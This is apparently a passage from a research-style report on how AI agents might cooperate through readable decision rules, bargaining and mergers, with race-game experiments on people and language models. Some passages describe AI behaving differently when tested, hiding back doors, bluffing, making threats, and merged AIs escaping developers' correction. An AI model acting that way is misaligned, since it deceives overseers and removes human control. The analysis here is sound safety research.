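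Trusting programs can do better when they can prove less about each other. If proofs were limited to 10 characters, two trusting programs would take care because neither could prove anything useful. Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. If two organisations cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal, opening their books could make each confident that the other will betray it. They advise such organisations to adopt stricter policies before becoming transparent. An AI company, for example, would replace "hold back unless we are sure they are racing" with "hold back only once we are sure they will hold back too".

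They also describe how two institutions might use the strict rule, through a document they call a cooperative affidavit. Representatives of each institution inspect the other's policies, culture and staff, and attach their findings to a signed prediction that both institutions will cooperate. Each institution already has a policy of cooperating once it knows that the other will, so when it reads the document and concludes that the other will cooperate, it cooperates too. The document is circular in the same way as the proof, and it adds no penalties.

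Most of the difficulty is in inspecting an organisation. A program's text determines what it will do, but an organisation's policies and culture allow exceptions, and a new chief executive could change them after the inspection. An affidavit might help two institutions that are both inclined to cooperate but unsure of each other, though it gives much weaker protection against one that has prepared to deceive its inspectors.

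### Eight programs with a partial view

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of its roughly 159,000 lines over about two months. Intuition is unreliable in this area, even among experts. Critch and colleagues had included, as an easy exercise, a program that races if it can prove that taking care would lead the other agent to race. They answered that this program would take care when paired with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues used Löb's theorem to show that this answer was wrong.

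They then had eight programs play one another, using the same four payoffs as the table in the first section. Four of the eight base their choice on how the other program would treat a program that always takes care, one that always races, or both. One of these four, EBot, also considers how the other would treat EBot itself. Their results show how well each program does against its own copy and against the strict program, which Duclaux and colleagues call DupocBot:

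| Program | When it takes care | Payoff against its copy | Payoff against DupocBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | Never | 0 | 0 |
| TitForTatBot | If the other would take care with CooperateBot | 2 | 2 |
| DBot | If the other would race against DefectBot | 0 | −1 |
| OBot | If the other would take care with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | 0 | 0 |
| EBot | If the other would race against DefectBot, and would take care with CooperateBot or EBot | 2 | −1 |
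| DupocBot (strict) | If it can prove that the other will take care with it | 2 | 2 |
| CupodBot (trusting) | Unless it can prove that the other will race against it | 0 | −1 |

No program gets more than 2 against DupocBot, so a player facing DupocBot cannot do better than submit DupocBot too. The payoffs for DBot and EBot in the last column depend on an unsolved problem in logic. Both take care with DupocBot because DupocBot would race against DefectBot after its search for a proof failed. To predict that they will take care, DupocBot has to prove, within its length limit, that a search with the same limit fails. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues assume in their main results that it does not. If it does, both sides would take care in those two pairings and get 2 each.

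With these eight programs, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always take care and get 2. In the second, each player chooses at random among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both then take care 11 times in 18, and each gets 1.5 on average. In the third, both always race and get 0.

Every equilibrium in the fully cooperative group gives DupocBot a probability of at least one in nine. Without DupocBot, the players would have to rely on CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. If CooperateBot's share is above two-thirds, DefectBot gets more than 2 by exploiting it. But any share that goes to TitForTatBot instead gives OBot more than 2, because OBot exploits TitForTatBot. DupocBot races against both DefectBot and OBot, and a share of one in nine is just enough that players don't gain by switching to either.

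Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs with higher payoffs became more common. From random starting mixtures, every population ended in full cooperation. The share that did so fell to 97.5% when they added two more programs, and to 95.9% when they reversed the assumption about the unsolved problem. These results are encouraging, but the simulations allow programs to fail and disappear many times. A few AI companies making one or two very large decisions have much less chance to learn this way.

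So far each program has read the other's exact text. In real cases, an agent might know only that another belongs to the same family of AI models, or how it answered some test questions. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the opponent might be. Each program's caution level sets how high a probability it requires before taking care. At a caution level of 0.8, it takes care only if it assigns a total probability of at least 80% to programs with which it would take care.

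Transparency here means the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the available information removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). In one set of tests, the information depended on how similarly the programs behaved, and in another on how similar their code was. Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With information about behaviour and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual racing at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

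Less cautious programs needed less information. At a caution level of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for information about behaviour and 0.07 for information about code. At a caution level of 1, they needed full transparency. Below the threshold, populations ended in mutual racing, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled without settling. When Duclaux and colleagues reversed their assumption about the unsolved problem, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

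These results are more favourable to openness than the models of capability transparency, where seeing a rival close behind could make a developer take more risks. But the thresholds come from a fixed list of eight programs, none of which was written to resemble a cooperative program while behaving differently. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but behaves however the player chooses, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise over programs are those of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means mutual racing. A developer could therefore know almost everything about its rival's program and still gain nothing, if it can't see the detail that decides whether the rival races.

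### Which bargain, and who commits first

Even with full transparency, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If B submits a program that always races, A can do no better than race too. Duclaux and colleagues prove that every equilibrium of the ordinary game survives at every level of transparency, provided the players don't randomize.

There are also many ways to divide the gains. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, provided each player gets at least as much as it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Here that minimum is 0. Suppose both programs specify that A always takes care, that B takes care half the time, and that each races if the other's program differs. On average, A then gets 0.5 and B gets 2.5. This is an equilibrium, because a player that changes its program gets at most 0.

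A and B may therefore both want to cooperate but fail to agree on terms. If A's program cooperates only on equal terms and B's cooperates only under the lopsided deal, both race and get 0. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) studies this failure. Earlier work mostly ignored it by assuming that the players had already settled on an equilibrium.

Whoever commits first may be able to dictate the terms. Suppose B publishes an unchangeable program that takes care half the time if A always takes care, and always races if A doesn't. After reading it, A can give in by always taking care, for a payoff of 0.5, or race, for a payoff of 0. If A considers only the consequences from that point on, it will give in. Both agents therefore have an incentive to commit before they have thought much about what would be fair. In such a commitment race, both might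 publish the same demand at once. Both would then race, because neither program always takes care.

The order of commitment depends on what each agent knows when it commits, and clock time matters only because it affects that knowledge. B's demand would not influence an agent that fixed its policy before learning of it. An agent that expects extortion therefore has a reason to commit before reading the other's program, which complicates a scheme that depends on agents reading each other's programs.

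One defence is to accept unfair demands only some of the time. If A accepts B's lopsided deal with a probability just below 80% and otherwise races, B can expect slightly less than 2, so it would do better to propose equal treatment. If B makes the demand anyway, A gets about 0.4 instead of 0.5, but B has no reason to make it if it knows the policy beforehand. The defence is less reliable when the parties sincerely disagree about what is fair, since each may then punish the other for an offer that seemed reasonable to the side making it. A compulsory delay before any commitment becomes binding would give both sides time to withdraw incompatible demands, although they might then compete over when to withdraw.

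*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that agents able to make believable promises may also be able to make believable threats. Ransomware, for example, works better if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's data after payment. An AI that controlled weapons could make a complicated set of demands and leave no doubt that it would carry out its threat if they weren't met.

### Reading a neural network

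The programs in these theories are a few lines long, with a visible condition that decides between care and racing. A modern AI model contains billions of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The weights determine how the model responds to any input, but the rule for when to race isn't written out anywhere in them. Nobody knows how to prove from a large model's weights what it will do in a new situation, so a rival with a complete copy could still be unable to run the strict program's test on it.

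Developers can test a model's behaviour instead, but tests cover only the inputs somebody tries. A model that recognises tests could take care in every one and race in real use, which is one of the undetectable changes that Duclaux and colleagues' theorem covers. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports that several features that help people oversee AI systems are getting weaker. Duclaux and colleagues hope that research into models' internal workings will eventually identify the parts that matter for a decision, but they acknowledge a large gap between their small programs and a language model.

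A developer could avoid the problem by letting a short, readable program make the decision. Language models can already write programs for games of this kind, as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes. But the program would have to control what matters, such as access to the computers that train the next model. If managers could switch on another data centre, a rival would learn very little from reading the program. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) adds that revealing source code may be impractical, and that agents may have incompatible ways of making commitments.

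### What the agents give up

Decision transparency doesn't change either agent's goals, which is its main attraction compared with a merger. A may still care only about its own payoff, and it submits a cooperative program because that is the best way to get 2. The agents need no ruler or shared values, and each decides for itself which program to submit.

The agent loses more secrecy than the theory suggests. In the theoretical models, A reveals only a decision rule. If that rule is built into an AI model's weights, A may have to give B the technology they are competing over. Inspectors sworn to secrecy could reduce this loss, but B would then have to trust the inspectors.

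Agents also face pressure to be simple. The strict program cooperates only with programs whose good behaviour it can prove within its limit. Critch and colleagues note that it does not cooperate with a program too tangled for it to analyse, even if that program would have taken care. In a world of strict programs, an agent would have to make decisions in ways that others could follow, which might rule out some of its best reasoning.

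The agent must also give up the freedom to change its mind. Once A knows that B will take care, A would gain 1 by racing, so the arrangement works only if A can no longer switch to racing. The same restriction prevents A from adapting if circumstances change or correcting a mistake in its original program.

When the agent is an AI, the people responsible for it lose some of this freedom too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments may be believable only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives people a reason to delegate more to AI agents. A company that kept an emergency stop for its AI could use it to break its promise. It could write the stop into the published rule and require the rival's consent to use it, but then neither company could shut the system down alone.

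## Theory: giving AIs one goal or merging them

Two AIs that can read each other's decision rules still have separate aims. They have to renegotiate whenever something unforeseen happens, and each has to keep checking that the other is running the program it showed. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, suggested that AIs might find merging more efficient than staying separate.

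### Trade or merge

Dai began with two companies that want to work together. If they trade, they pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the losses that occur when managers pursue their own interests.

AIs might escape the agency costs too. Two AIs would build a third that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then give it all their information and physical assets. Because the new AI would have no interests apart from this compromise, the original AIs would need to verify its goal only once, while building it, and nobody would have to supervise it for ever. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. If that is right, any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton to get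 the most out of cooperation. The enmity that drives the race models would then disappear, because no rivals would remain.

The AIs can design the successor to protect whichever of them hands over its assets first, which would otherwise be vulnerable to the other. The successor carries out the compromise only if both hand over their assets. If only A does, it acts exactly as A would have acted alone. A therefore loses nothing by handing over, whether B does the same or openly refuses. But this doesn't protect A if B hands over most of its assets and hides the rest.

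In a simple model, two players each name a joint plan and a fallback, and a merged machine carries out the plan if both name the same one. This can sustain the same bargains that Tennenholtz found for programs that read each other's code. A merger also provides a single decision-maker for later choices that nobody foresaw.

Agents that cannot merge may still be able to change their own goals. Dai suggested that each could rewrite itself to pursue the common utility function and carry on as a separate machine. As in the race table, one side could secretly keep its old selfish goal, so Dai required that somebody verify and enforce the change, perhaps a third party that both sides trust. But as agents combine into larger blocs, fewer outsiders remain to do this. Dai asked who would do it once only two blocs were left, and thought the process might stop there, short of a singleton. Two powerful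 blocs would then have no outsider to check them, leaving them in much the same position as two developers in a race.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual argument for a weighted average is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns lotteries, meaning gambles over outcomes. Suppose each member of a group ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the group's own ranking works the same way, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is. Then the group's utility function *U* must be a weighted sum of the members' functions, give or take a constant:

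*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

If the group also prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do, none of the weights needs to be negative. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls this condition Ex-Ante Pareto because it applies before chance settles the outcome. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, condenses the several versions of the result into one.

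Suppose the group has two members, A and B. Each lottery then has a pair of expected utilities, one for each member. If two lotteries have the same pair, both members are indifferent between them, so the group must be too. The group's value for a lottery can therefore depend only on its pair. Because the group also uses expected utility, its value for an even chance of two lotteries is halfway between its values for each. A function of two numbers that preserves averages in this way is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

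The theorem doesn't determine the weights. A utility function has no natural unit, so multiplying all of A's utilities by ten leaves A's choices unchanged but makes A count for ten times as much in the sum. In the race table, only lopsided weights would make a difference, but in other cases smaller differences in the weights can change the result.

### Paperclips, staples and a coin

In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (September 2008), Dai gave two counterexamples to the July proposal. In the first, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or take half the universe each, so they have good reason to cooperate.

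A weighted sum gives them no way to do so. Suppose a merged AI would have an 80% chance of reaching the target if it concentrated on paperclips and a 79% chance if it concentrated on staples. With equal weights, paperclips are worth 0.80 and staples 0.79, so the merged AI makes only paperclips. The staple maker can work this out beforehand and refuses to merge. Shifting the weights slightly towards staples reverses the problem. At one exact ratio the merged AI would be indifferent, but the slightest news about either project would then make it pursue only one of them.

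If the AIs tossed a coin to choose between the two projects, their chances of success would be 40% and 39.5%, which both might accept. But an agent that maximises expected utility never values a coin toss above the better of its two results, and here the toss is worth 0.795 to the merged AI, less than the 0.80 from paperclips. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might refuse to merge into a rational AI but agree to merge into an "irrational" one, and that standard decision theory, built for individuals, may not suit an agent that represents a group.

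A less drastic repair is to choose the weights by lottery. The two AIs agree on a probability for each set of weights, and their successor draws one set at the start, then acts as an ordinary maximiser with those weights. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives a merged machine this ability and stresses that it chooses "once and for all", so that it doesn't flip-flop between policies.

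Separate parties would have trouble keeping to such a draw. Suppose everybody knows that country A would have a 90% chance of defeating country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could save the money by rolling a ten-sided die and letting A take over on nine of the ten numbers. But if A loses the roll, it can go to war anyway. That raises B's overall chance of being conquered from 90% to 99%, so B has no reason to agree. If both had already handed their forces to a jointly built successor, no separate A would remain to break the deal.

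This repair may eliminate one side's values altogether, but only when the parties' goals are all-or-nothing or when each extra unit of a resource is worth as much to them as the last. If returns diminish, a weighted sum divides the resource without a lottery. For example, if two people each value a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20, then with equal weights, sharing is worth 40 in total, while giving the whole cake to one person is worth 30.

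### Disagreement about facts

In Dai's second counterexample, two AIs that want the same sort of thing but hold different beliefs find an alien safe with a combination lock. Each attempt to open it costs $1, which either AI could spend elsewhere for 2 units of utility. Each values the contents at 3 units. Each is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. The July proposal would have averaged the AIs' beliefs as well as their utility functions. The merged AI would therefore give each guess a probability of 45%, expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 from trying it, which is less than 2, and leave the safe shut. Both AIs foresee this and refuse to merge.

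A voluntary merger has to look good to each AI by its own beliefs, and neither AI thinks its own guess is wrong. An outsider might still favor the merged AI, since the two guesses can't both be right and at least one of the AIs is badly mistaken.

Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, worked out what a joint agent must do in such cases. In their example, which uses the cake values above, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake after seeing its colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

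No robot with fixed weights can carry it out. Whatever the cake's colour, such a robot gives Bob everything if Alice's weight is below a third, halves the cake if her weight is between a third and two-thirds, and gives Alice everything if it is above two-thirds. Critch and Russell prove that a policy is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no Pareto improvement on it is possible, only if it judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party gave to whatever the agent has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, their weights are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice now has 90% of the total weight and gets the cake. When the parties share the same beliefs, their relative weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's formula.

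The same rule fixes the problem in the safe example. A merged AI could try both guesses and give the contents to whichever side guessed right, and each side would again expect 2.7 from its own attempt.

In effect, the merged AI settles a running series of bets over who controls its goals. Suppose A thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening each day, and B thinks 40%. If it happens on 60 days out of 100, the ratio of their weights shifts in A's favour by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. B keeps about 0.03% of the weight, although its forecasts were only moderately worse. B agreed to this because it expected to win. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the contract holds only if the parties are still willing to honour it after the bets are settled. B can't object if it is an AI that has dissolved itself into the merger, though a government or company still could.

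It also seems odd to give a party's values more influence because it predicted the weather better. The parties could avoid much of this by sharing their evidence first, since most of the betting disappears if they agree on the facts. But information is valuable, and Critch suggests that one side might trade some of its influence for what the other knows.

### Setting the weights

Every Pareto-optimal bargain corresponds to some set of weights, including the one in which A gets all the weight and B gets none. To choose among them, negotiators need to know what each party would get if the talks failed, which economists call the disagreement point. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) defines the Nash bargaining solution as the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains above their disagreement points. In the race table, with mutual racing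 as the disagreement point, the solution is mutual care, where the product is 2 × 2 = 4.

A plain sum of utilities ignores what happens if talks fail, which *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) treats as the basic difference between it and the Nash product. The Nash product is built around agreement, so it depends on what each party would get without a deal. This makes the bargain acceptable to strong parties, but it also rewards threats.

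To see how, suppose two AIs have 100 units of resources to divide, and each values every unit equally. If talks fail, they fight and end up with 20 each. The Nash solution gives each side its fallback plus half of what is left over, which is 50 each. Before the talks, either AI can spend 10 of the 100 units on weapons that would cut the other's fallback to 0. The agreed shares are then as follows:

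| | B does not arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A does not arm** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 35, B gets 55 |
| **A arms** | A gets 55, B gets 35 | A gets 40, B gets 40 |

Arming is the dominant strategy for both, so they waste 20 units on weapons that neither ever uses. The merger was supposed to end the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the dilemma recurs in the period before they merge. For AI companies, the equivalent of arming might be racing for a few more months to improve their bargaining position.

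One answer is that clever AIs would skip this stage. Both can see that they would arm equally and finish with equal shares, so they could agree on 50 each at the outset and save the resources they would have spent on arms. The same reasoning works if one side is stronger, provided they agree on how an arms race or a war would go. Hidden advantages make that difficult, because an AI with a secret weapon may lose the benefit of it by proving that it exists. The other AI could promise a larger share if an agreed inspection confirms the secret, but the inspector would have to be neutral and able to enforce the promise. Creating such an inspector would mean building much of the merged AI before bargaining starts.

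Bluffing takes fewer resources than arming. Critch notes that a party has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal, so that the other side offers it a higher weight. It may also misreport its beliefs to make the machine's decisions appear to affect it more than they do. A voluntary merger would need a way to learn each party's goals and beliefs without rewarding lying. Critch lists this as an unsolved problem and rates it harder than most of the others on the list. More capable AIs may be better at detecting bluffs, but they may also be better at bluffing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes a comparison with adults, who can often stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own.

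Another approach tries to limit the damage from threats rather than prevent them. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) develops an idea from 2017. Suppose Alice might threaten to destroy something valuable to influence an AI that acts for somebody else. The AI's owner gives it an extra goal, such as preventing Alice from smashing a worthless vase, and makes this goal matter to it exactly as much as protecting the valuable thing. Alice can then win the same concessions by threatening the vase, and if the talks break down, only the vase is lost. Alice is no worse off, so she has no reason to resist the method. But she keeps all her bargaining power, so the method would not remove the incentive to arm shown in the table above.

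### Would merged AIs still need laws?

In a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai challenged an argument by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had compared people in a world of far more capable robots to pensioners choosing a country to retire to. Pensioners have few skills to offer and mainly need their hosts to respect their property. If the robots used the same laws to keep peace among themselves as they used with people, Hanson thought, people could live comfortably on their savings for a long time. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would do little to protect people.

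In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi defends a view close to Hanson's. If a group of AIs seized everything people own, each of those AIs would worry that it might be next. That fear would discourage work and investment, as it did when the Bolsheviks abolished most private property after 1917. So even AIs that had no use for people might leave people's property alone. Assadi accepts that the argument fails if AIs have no coordination problems, because property rights exist to solve those problems. The disagreement with Dai is therefore about how well AIs will coordinate.

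Assadi expects them to do better than people but far from perfectly. He considers a more limited form of Dai's proposal, "treaty bots", which are AIs that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party could hide a back door in the bot while building it, and a less sophisticated party might be unable to inspect it properly.

Daniel Filan, the interviewer in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), raised a different objection. If people produce nothing, AIs could draw an obvious line between those who do useful work and those who don't, and the useful AIs need not feel threatened. Assadi answered that an AI that is useful today will later be obsolete but still hold property, so it would not want to set a precedent for taking property from those who are no longer useful. His reply assumes that AIs will keep improving and that older ones will be unable to upgrade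 themselves to keep up.

It also depends on many AIs staying separate, and AIs can cut people out of a deal without merging completely. European powers fought one another for centuries and still divided up much of Africa among themselves. Assadi points out that conquerors seldom took everything, and that in an ordinary economy a man selling ice cream on the beach is safe from Amazon, which is far better organised. He thinks the danger is greatest if a powerful society of AIs forms apart from human society and then suddenly confronts it. A merger of the most capable AIs could produce that situation.

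Merger would also weaken people's bargaining position. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, proposes giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that people and AIs can build up peace through many small, mutually useful deals. How good those deals are for people may depend on how many AIs compete to make them. In the model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), two AIs can bid for a partnership with humans. If the losing AI would still get 60% of the full prize by working alone, each AI will offer the humans up to 40%. If the two AIs merged, humans would have only one AI to bargain with. In the model, as a single AI's bargaining power grows, the agreement approaches whatever the AI likes best among the shares that humans would accept.

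### AIs that people can correct

The other implication of Dai's post is more troubling for AI safety. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change how it works. Dai argued that such an AI seemingly could not merge with one that is not corrigible, or that is corrigible in a different way.

Suppose A lets its developer change its goals, and B is under nobody's control. If the merged AI also lets A's developer change its goals, that developer can rewrite the compromise the next day. B would in effect be giving the developer all its assets, so it will refuse. If the merged AI doesn't let A's developer change its goals, A has helped to remove its own developer's control, which a properly corrigible AI shouldn't do.

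Two corrigible AIs with different developers face a milder version of the problem. Their successor needs a single procedure for deciding on corrections. If both developers must consent, neither can stop the AI alone in an emergency, but if either can act alone, each has to trust the other not to misuse the power. The AIs therefore could not merge until their developers had agreed how to share authority. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't cover this, because it assumes the parties choose a policy at the start and then leave the machine to follow it. Critch and Russell list continuing human control as a subject for later work.

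Dai worried more about competition. If merging is as profitable as the 2008 argument suggests, corrigible AIs that can't merge will fall behind blocs of AIs that can. Developers who wanted their AIs to keep up would be under pressure to give up the power to correct them, so the race to build AI quickly would be followed by a race to give up control. This worry depends on mergers becoming possible while people still rely on that control. If AIs' ability to coordinate improves gradually, people may see them forming larger groups and have time to forbid or supervise this before it goes far. Dai was still concerned in November 2025, when *Problems I've tried to legibilize* listed AIs' high ability to coordinate, and the concentration of power that might follow, among the risks.

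### AIs without a utility function

Everything so far assumes that an AI has a utility function that it can show to other AIs and combine with theirs. Today's leading AIs are neural networks, with no explicit utility function written inside them. A 2023 forum post, *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, argued that if AIs have no explicit utility functions, the idea that they could merge utility functions is not much better than the idea that people could. It compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans.

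*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that people have no single utility function either, because evolution gave them many separate responses to different challenges, and these often conflict. Language models learn from texts that express a huge variety of human values, and the paper argues that no single function could capture them all. It also argues that a model can sometimes combine different perspectives into a synthesis that acknowledges the concerns behind each. Such a synthesis would be a kind of compromise, but it would have no weights that anyone could negotiate or check.

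Two papers relax the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend it to agents that can't rank every pair of options. They represent each agent by a set of utility functions, and the group by a set of rules for weighting and adding them. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the group violates the Pareto conditions by at most a small amount *ε*, its utility function stays within *ε*/2 of a weighted sum. Neither result helps with an agent whose preferences contradict each other from one context to the next.

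Dai gave two answers to the objection. First, AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with a utility function, or some other stable, explicit statement of their values, because it would protect them from manipulation and gradual changes in their goals, and make coordination easier. Second, AIs could merge without utility functions, by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise between their own. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps two people raising a child together, but Dai expects AIs to be able to do it on a large scale, far more easily and with fewer resources.

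The second answer seems stronger, since companies already build AIs by agreeing on data, instructions and tests, and two AIs could presumably do the same. But it weakens the claim that made merger attractive in 2008, that each side would need to verify the successor only once. If the successor is a neural network, one check would not show how it will behave in new situations. The two AIs could keep checking it after the handover, but that would bring back the need for ongoing supervision, and they would have no assets left to enforce their half of the bargain.

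Dai also pointed out that AIs with simple values would have an advantage under both answers. An AI that wants only paperclips can state its goal in a sentence and check fairly easily whether a successor shares it. An AI that cares about everything people care about has much more to explain and verify, so it would be slower to merge and more likely to lose some of its values when it did.

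## Experiments with people and AI agents

Nobody has built two AIs that can merge in the way Dai described, so the case for merging is still untested. Milder arrangements are easier to test, and researchers have put people and language models into small games with a race, a mediator, enforceable contracts, readable decision rules or a shared reward, and counted how often the players cooperated.

### People in a two-company race

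In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired strangers online and gave each the role of a technology company. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a winner, unlike a loser, could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

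As the first section noted, always playing unsafe leaves both players worse off than always playing safe only when the risk exceeds about 13%, so the 10% group faced no real dilemma. The temptation to play unsafe came mostly from the prize. In a nine-round race, a player who made one unsafe move against a rival who made none would win all 100 points. Even at the 90% maximum, one unsafe move brought only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 from staying safe.

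Before collecting data, Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a person's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict unsafe play. Neither prediction held. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average rate of unsafe play was 55.8% in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results, and its rate was 64.0%, a modest but statistically significant difference.

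Participants behaved much the same at the two higher risks, 60% and 90%, which is surprising because the best strategy differs between them. Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safe or unsafe. At 60%, the stable choice is to start unsafe, even though both players would do much better by staying safe. At 90%, it is to start safe and then copy.

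The clearest other pattern Domingos and Han found was that people responded in kind. The odds that a player would play unsafe were about twice as high if their rival had just done so. The evidence about falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. When a player had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction, with leaders more likely to play unsafe again. These findings were exploratory, and a player's position depends on earlier choices, so they don't establish that falling behind causes people to play unsafe.

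All the players could see their rival's last move, earnings, accumulated risk and position, which gave them more capability transparency than any AI company has today. But nobody played without it, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it made the race safer. Because players tended to respond in kind, transparency could either help or hurt: seeing an unsafe move tends to provoke another, while seeing a safe one makes it easier for the rival to stay safe.

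### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 played unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so 33% of the time.

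Claude Opus 5 played unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is close to the best policy for two copies that are bound to behave alike, because they earn slightly more by both racing than by both playing safe at 10%, and far less at 90%. But in this test, a careful model played only against another careful model. Against a different opponent, a player who is always safe can lose the whole prize to one unsafe move, and the results don't show how Claude Opus 5 would respond to that.

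People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. The human races covered all eleven, while those of Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The rival's last move best predicted the next choice for people and for Claude Sonnet 5, but GPT-5-nano's choices were tied mainly to its position in the race. A model can therefore have nearly the same average as people, as GPT-5.4-nano did at 54%, without playing like them.

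Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. By comparison, the human players' measured risk attitudes made almost no difference. These results partly support the proposal to give rival AIs a common goal, because today's models seem easy to steer towards restraint with a sentence or two. But a developer who wanted to cheat could steer them back just as easily.

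Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that more competitors usually bring more danger, but unsafe play did not rise steadily in these races. For GPT-5-nano, it rose from 16% with three companies to 27% with four, then fell to 22% with five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so this is at most weak evidence against the prediction.

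The models may not all have understood the game. When the researchers questioned Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that wasn't among the seven, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. Larger models probably do better, but a series of ordinary-looking moves doesn't prove that a model is following a strategy.

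### Reputation, repetition, mediators and contracts

Players in the race experiments could escape the dilemma only through restraint. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways out on six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and recorded more than 50,000 decisions.

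The models played four games. The first was the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the second was a three-player version in which each player can contribute to a common fund or rely on the others' contributions. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other decides whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price and the one with the lower price gets a bonus, so each has an incentive to undercut the other until both name the lowest price allowed.

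With no other arrangement in place, nearly all the models behaved selfishly nearly all the time. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added one of four arrangements:

- Under repetition, the same players met again and again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
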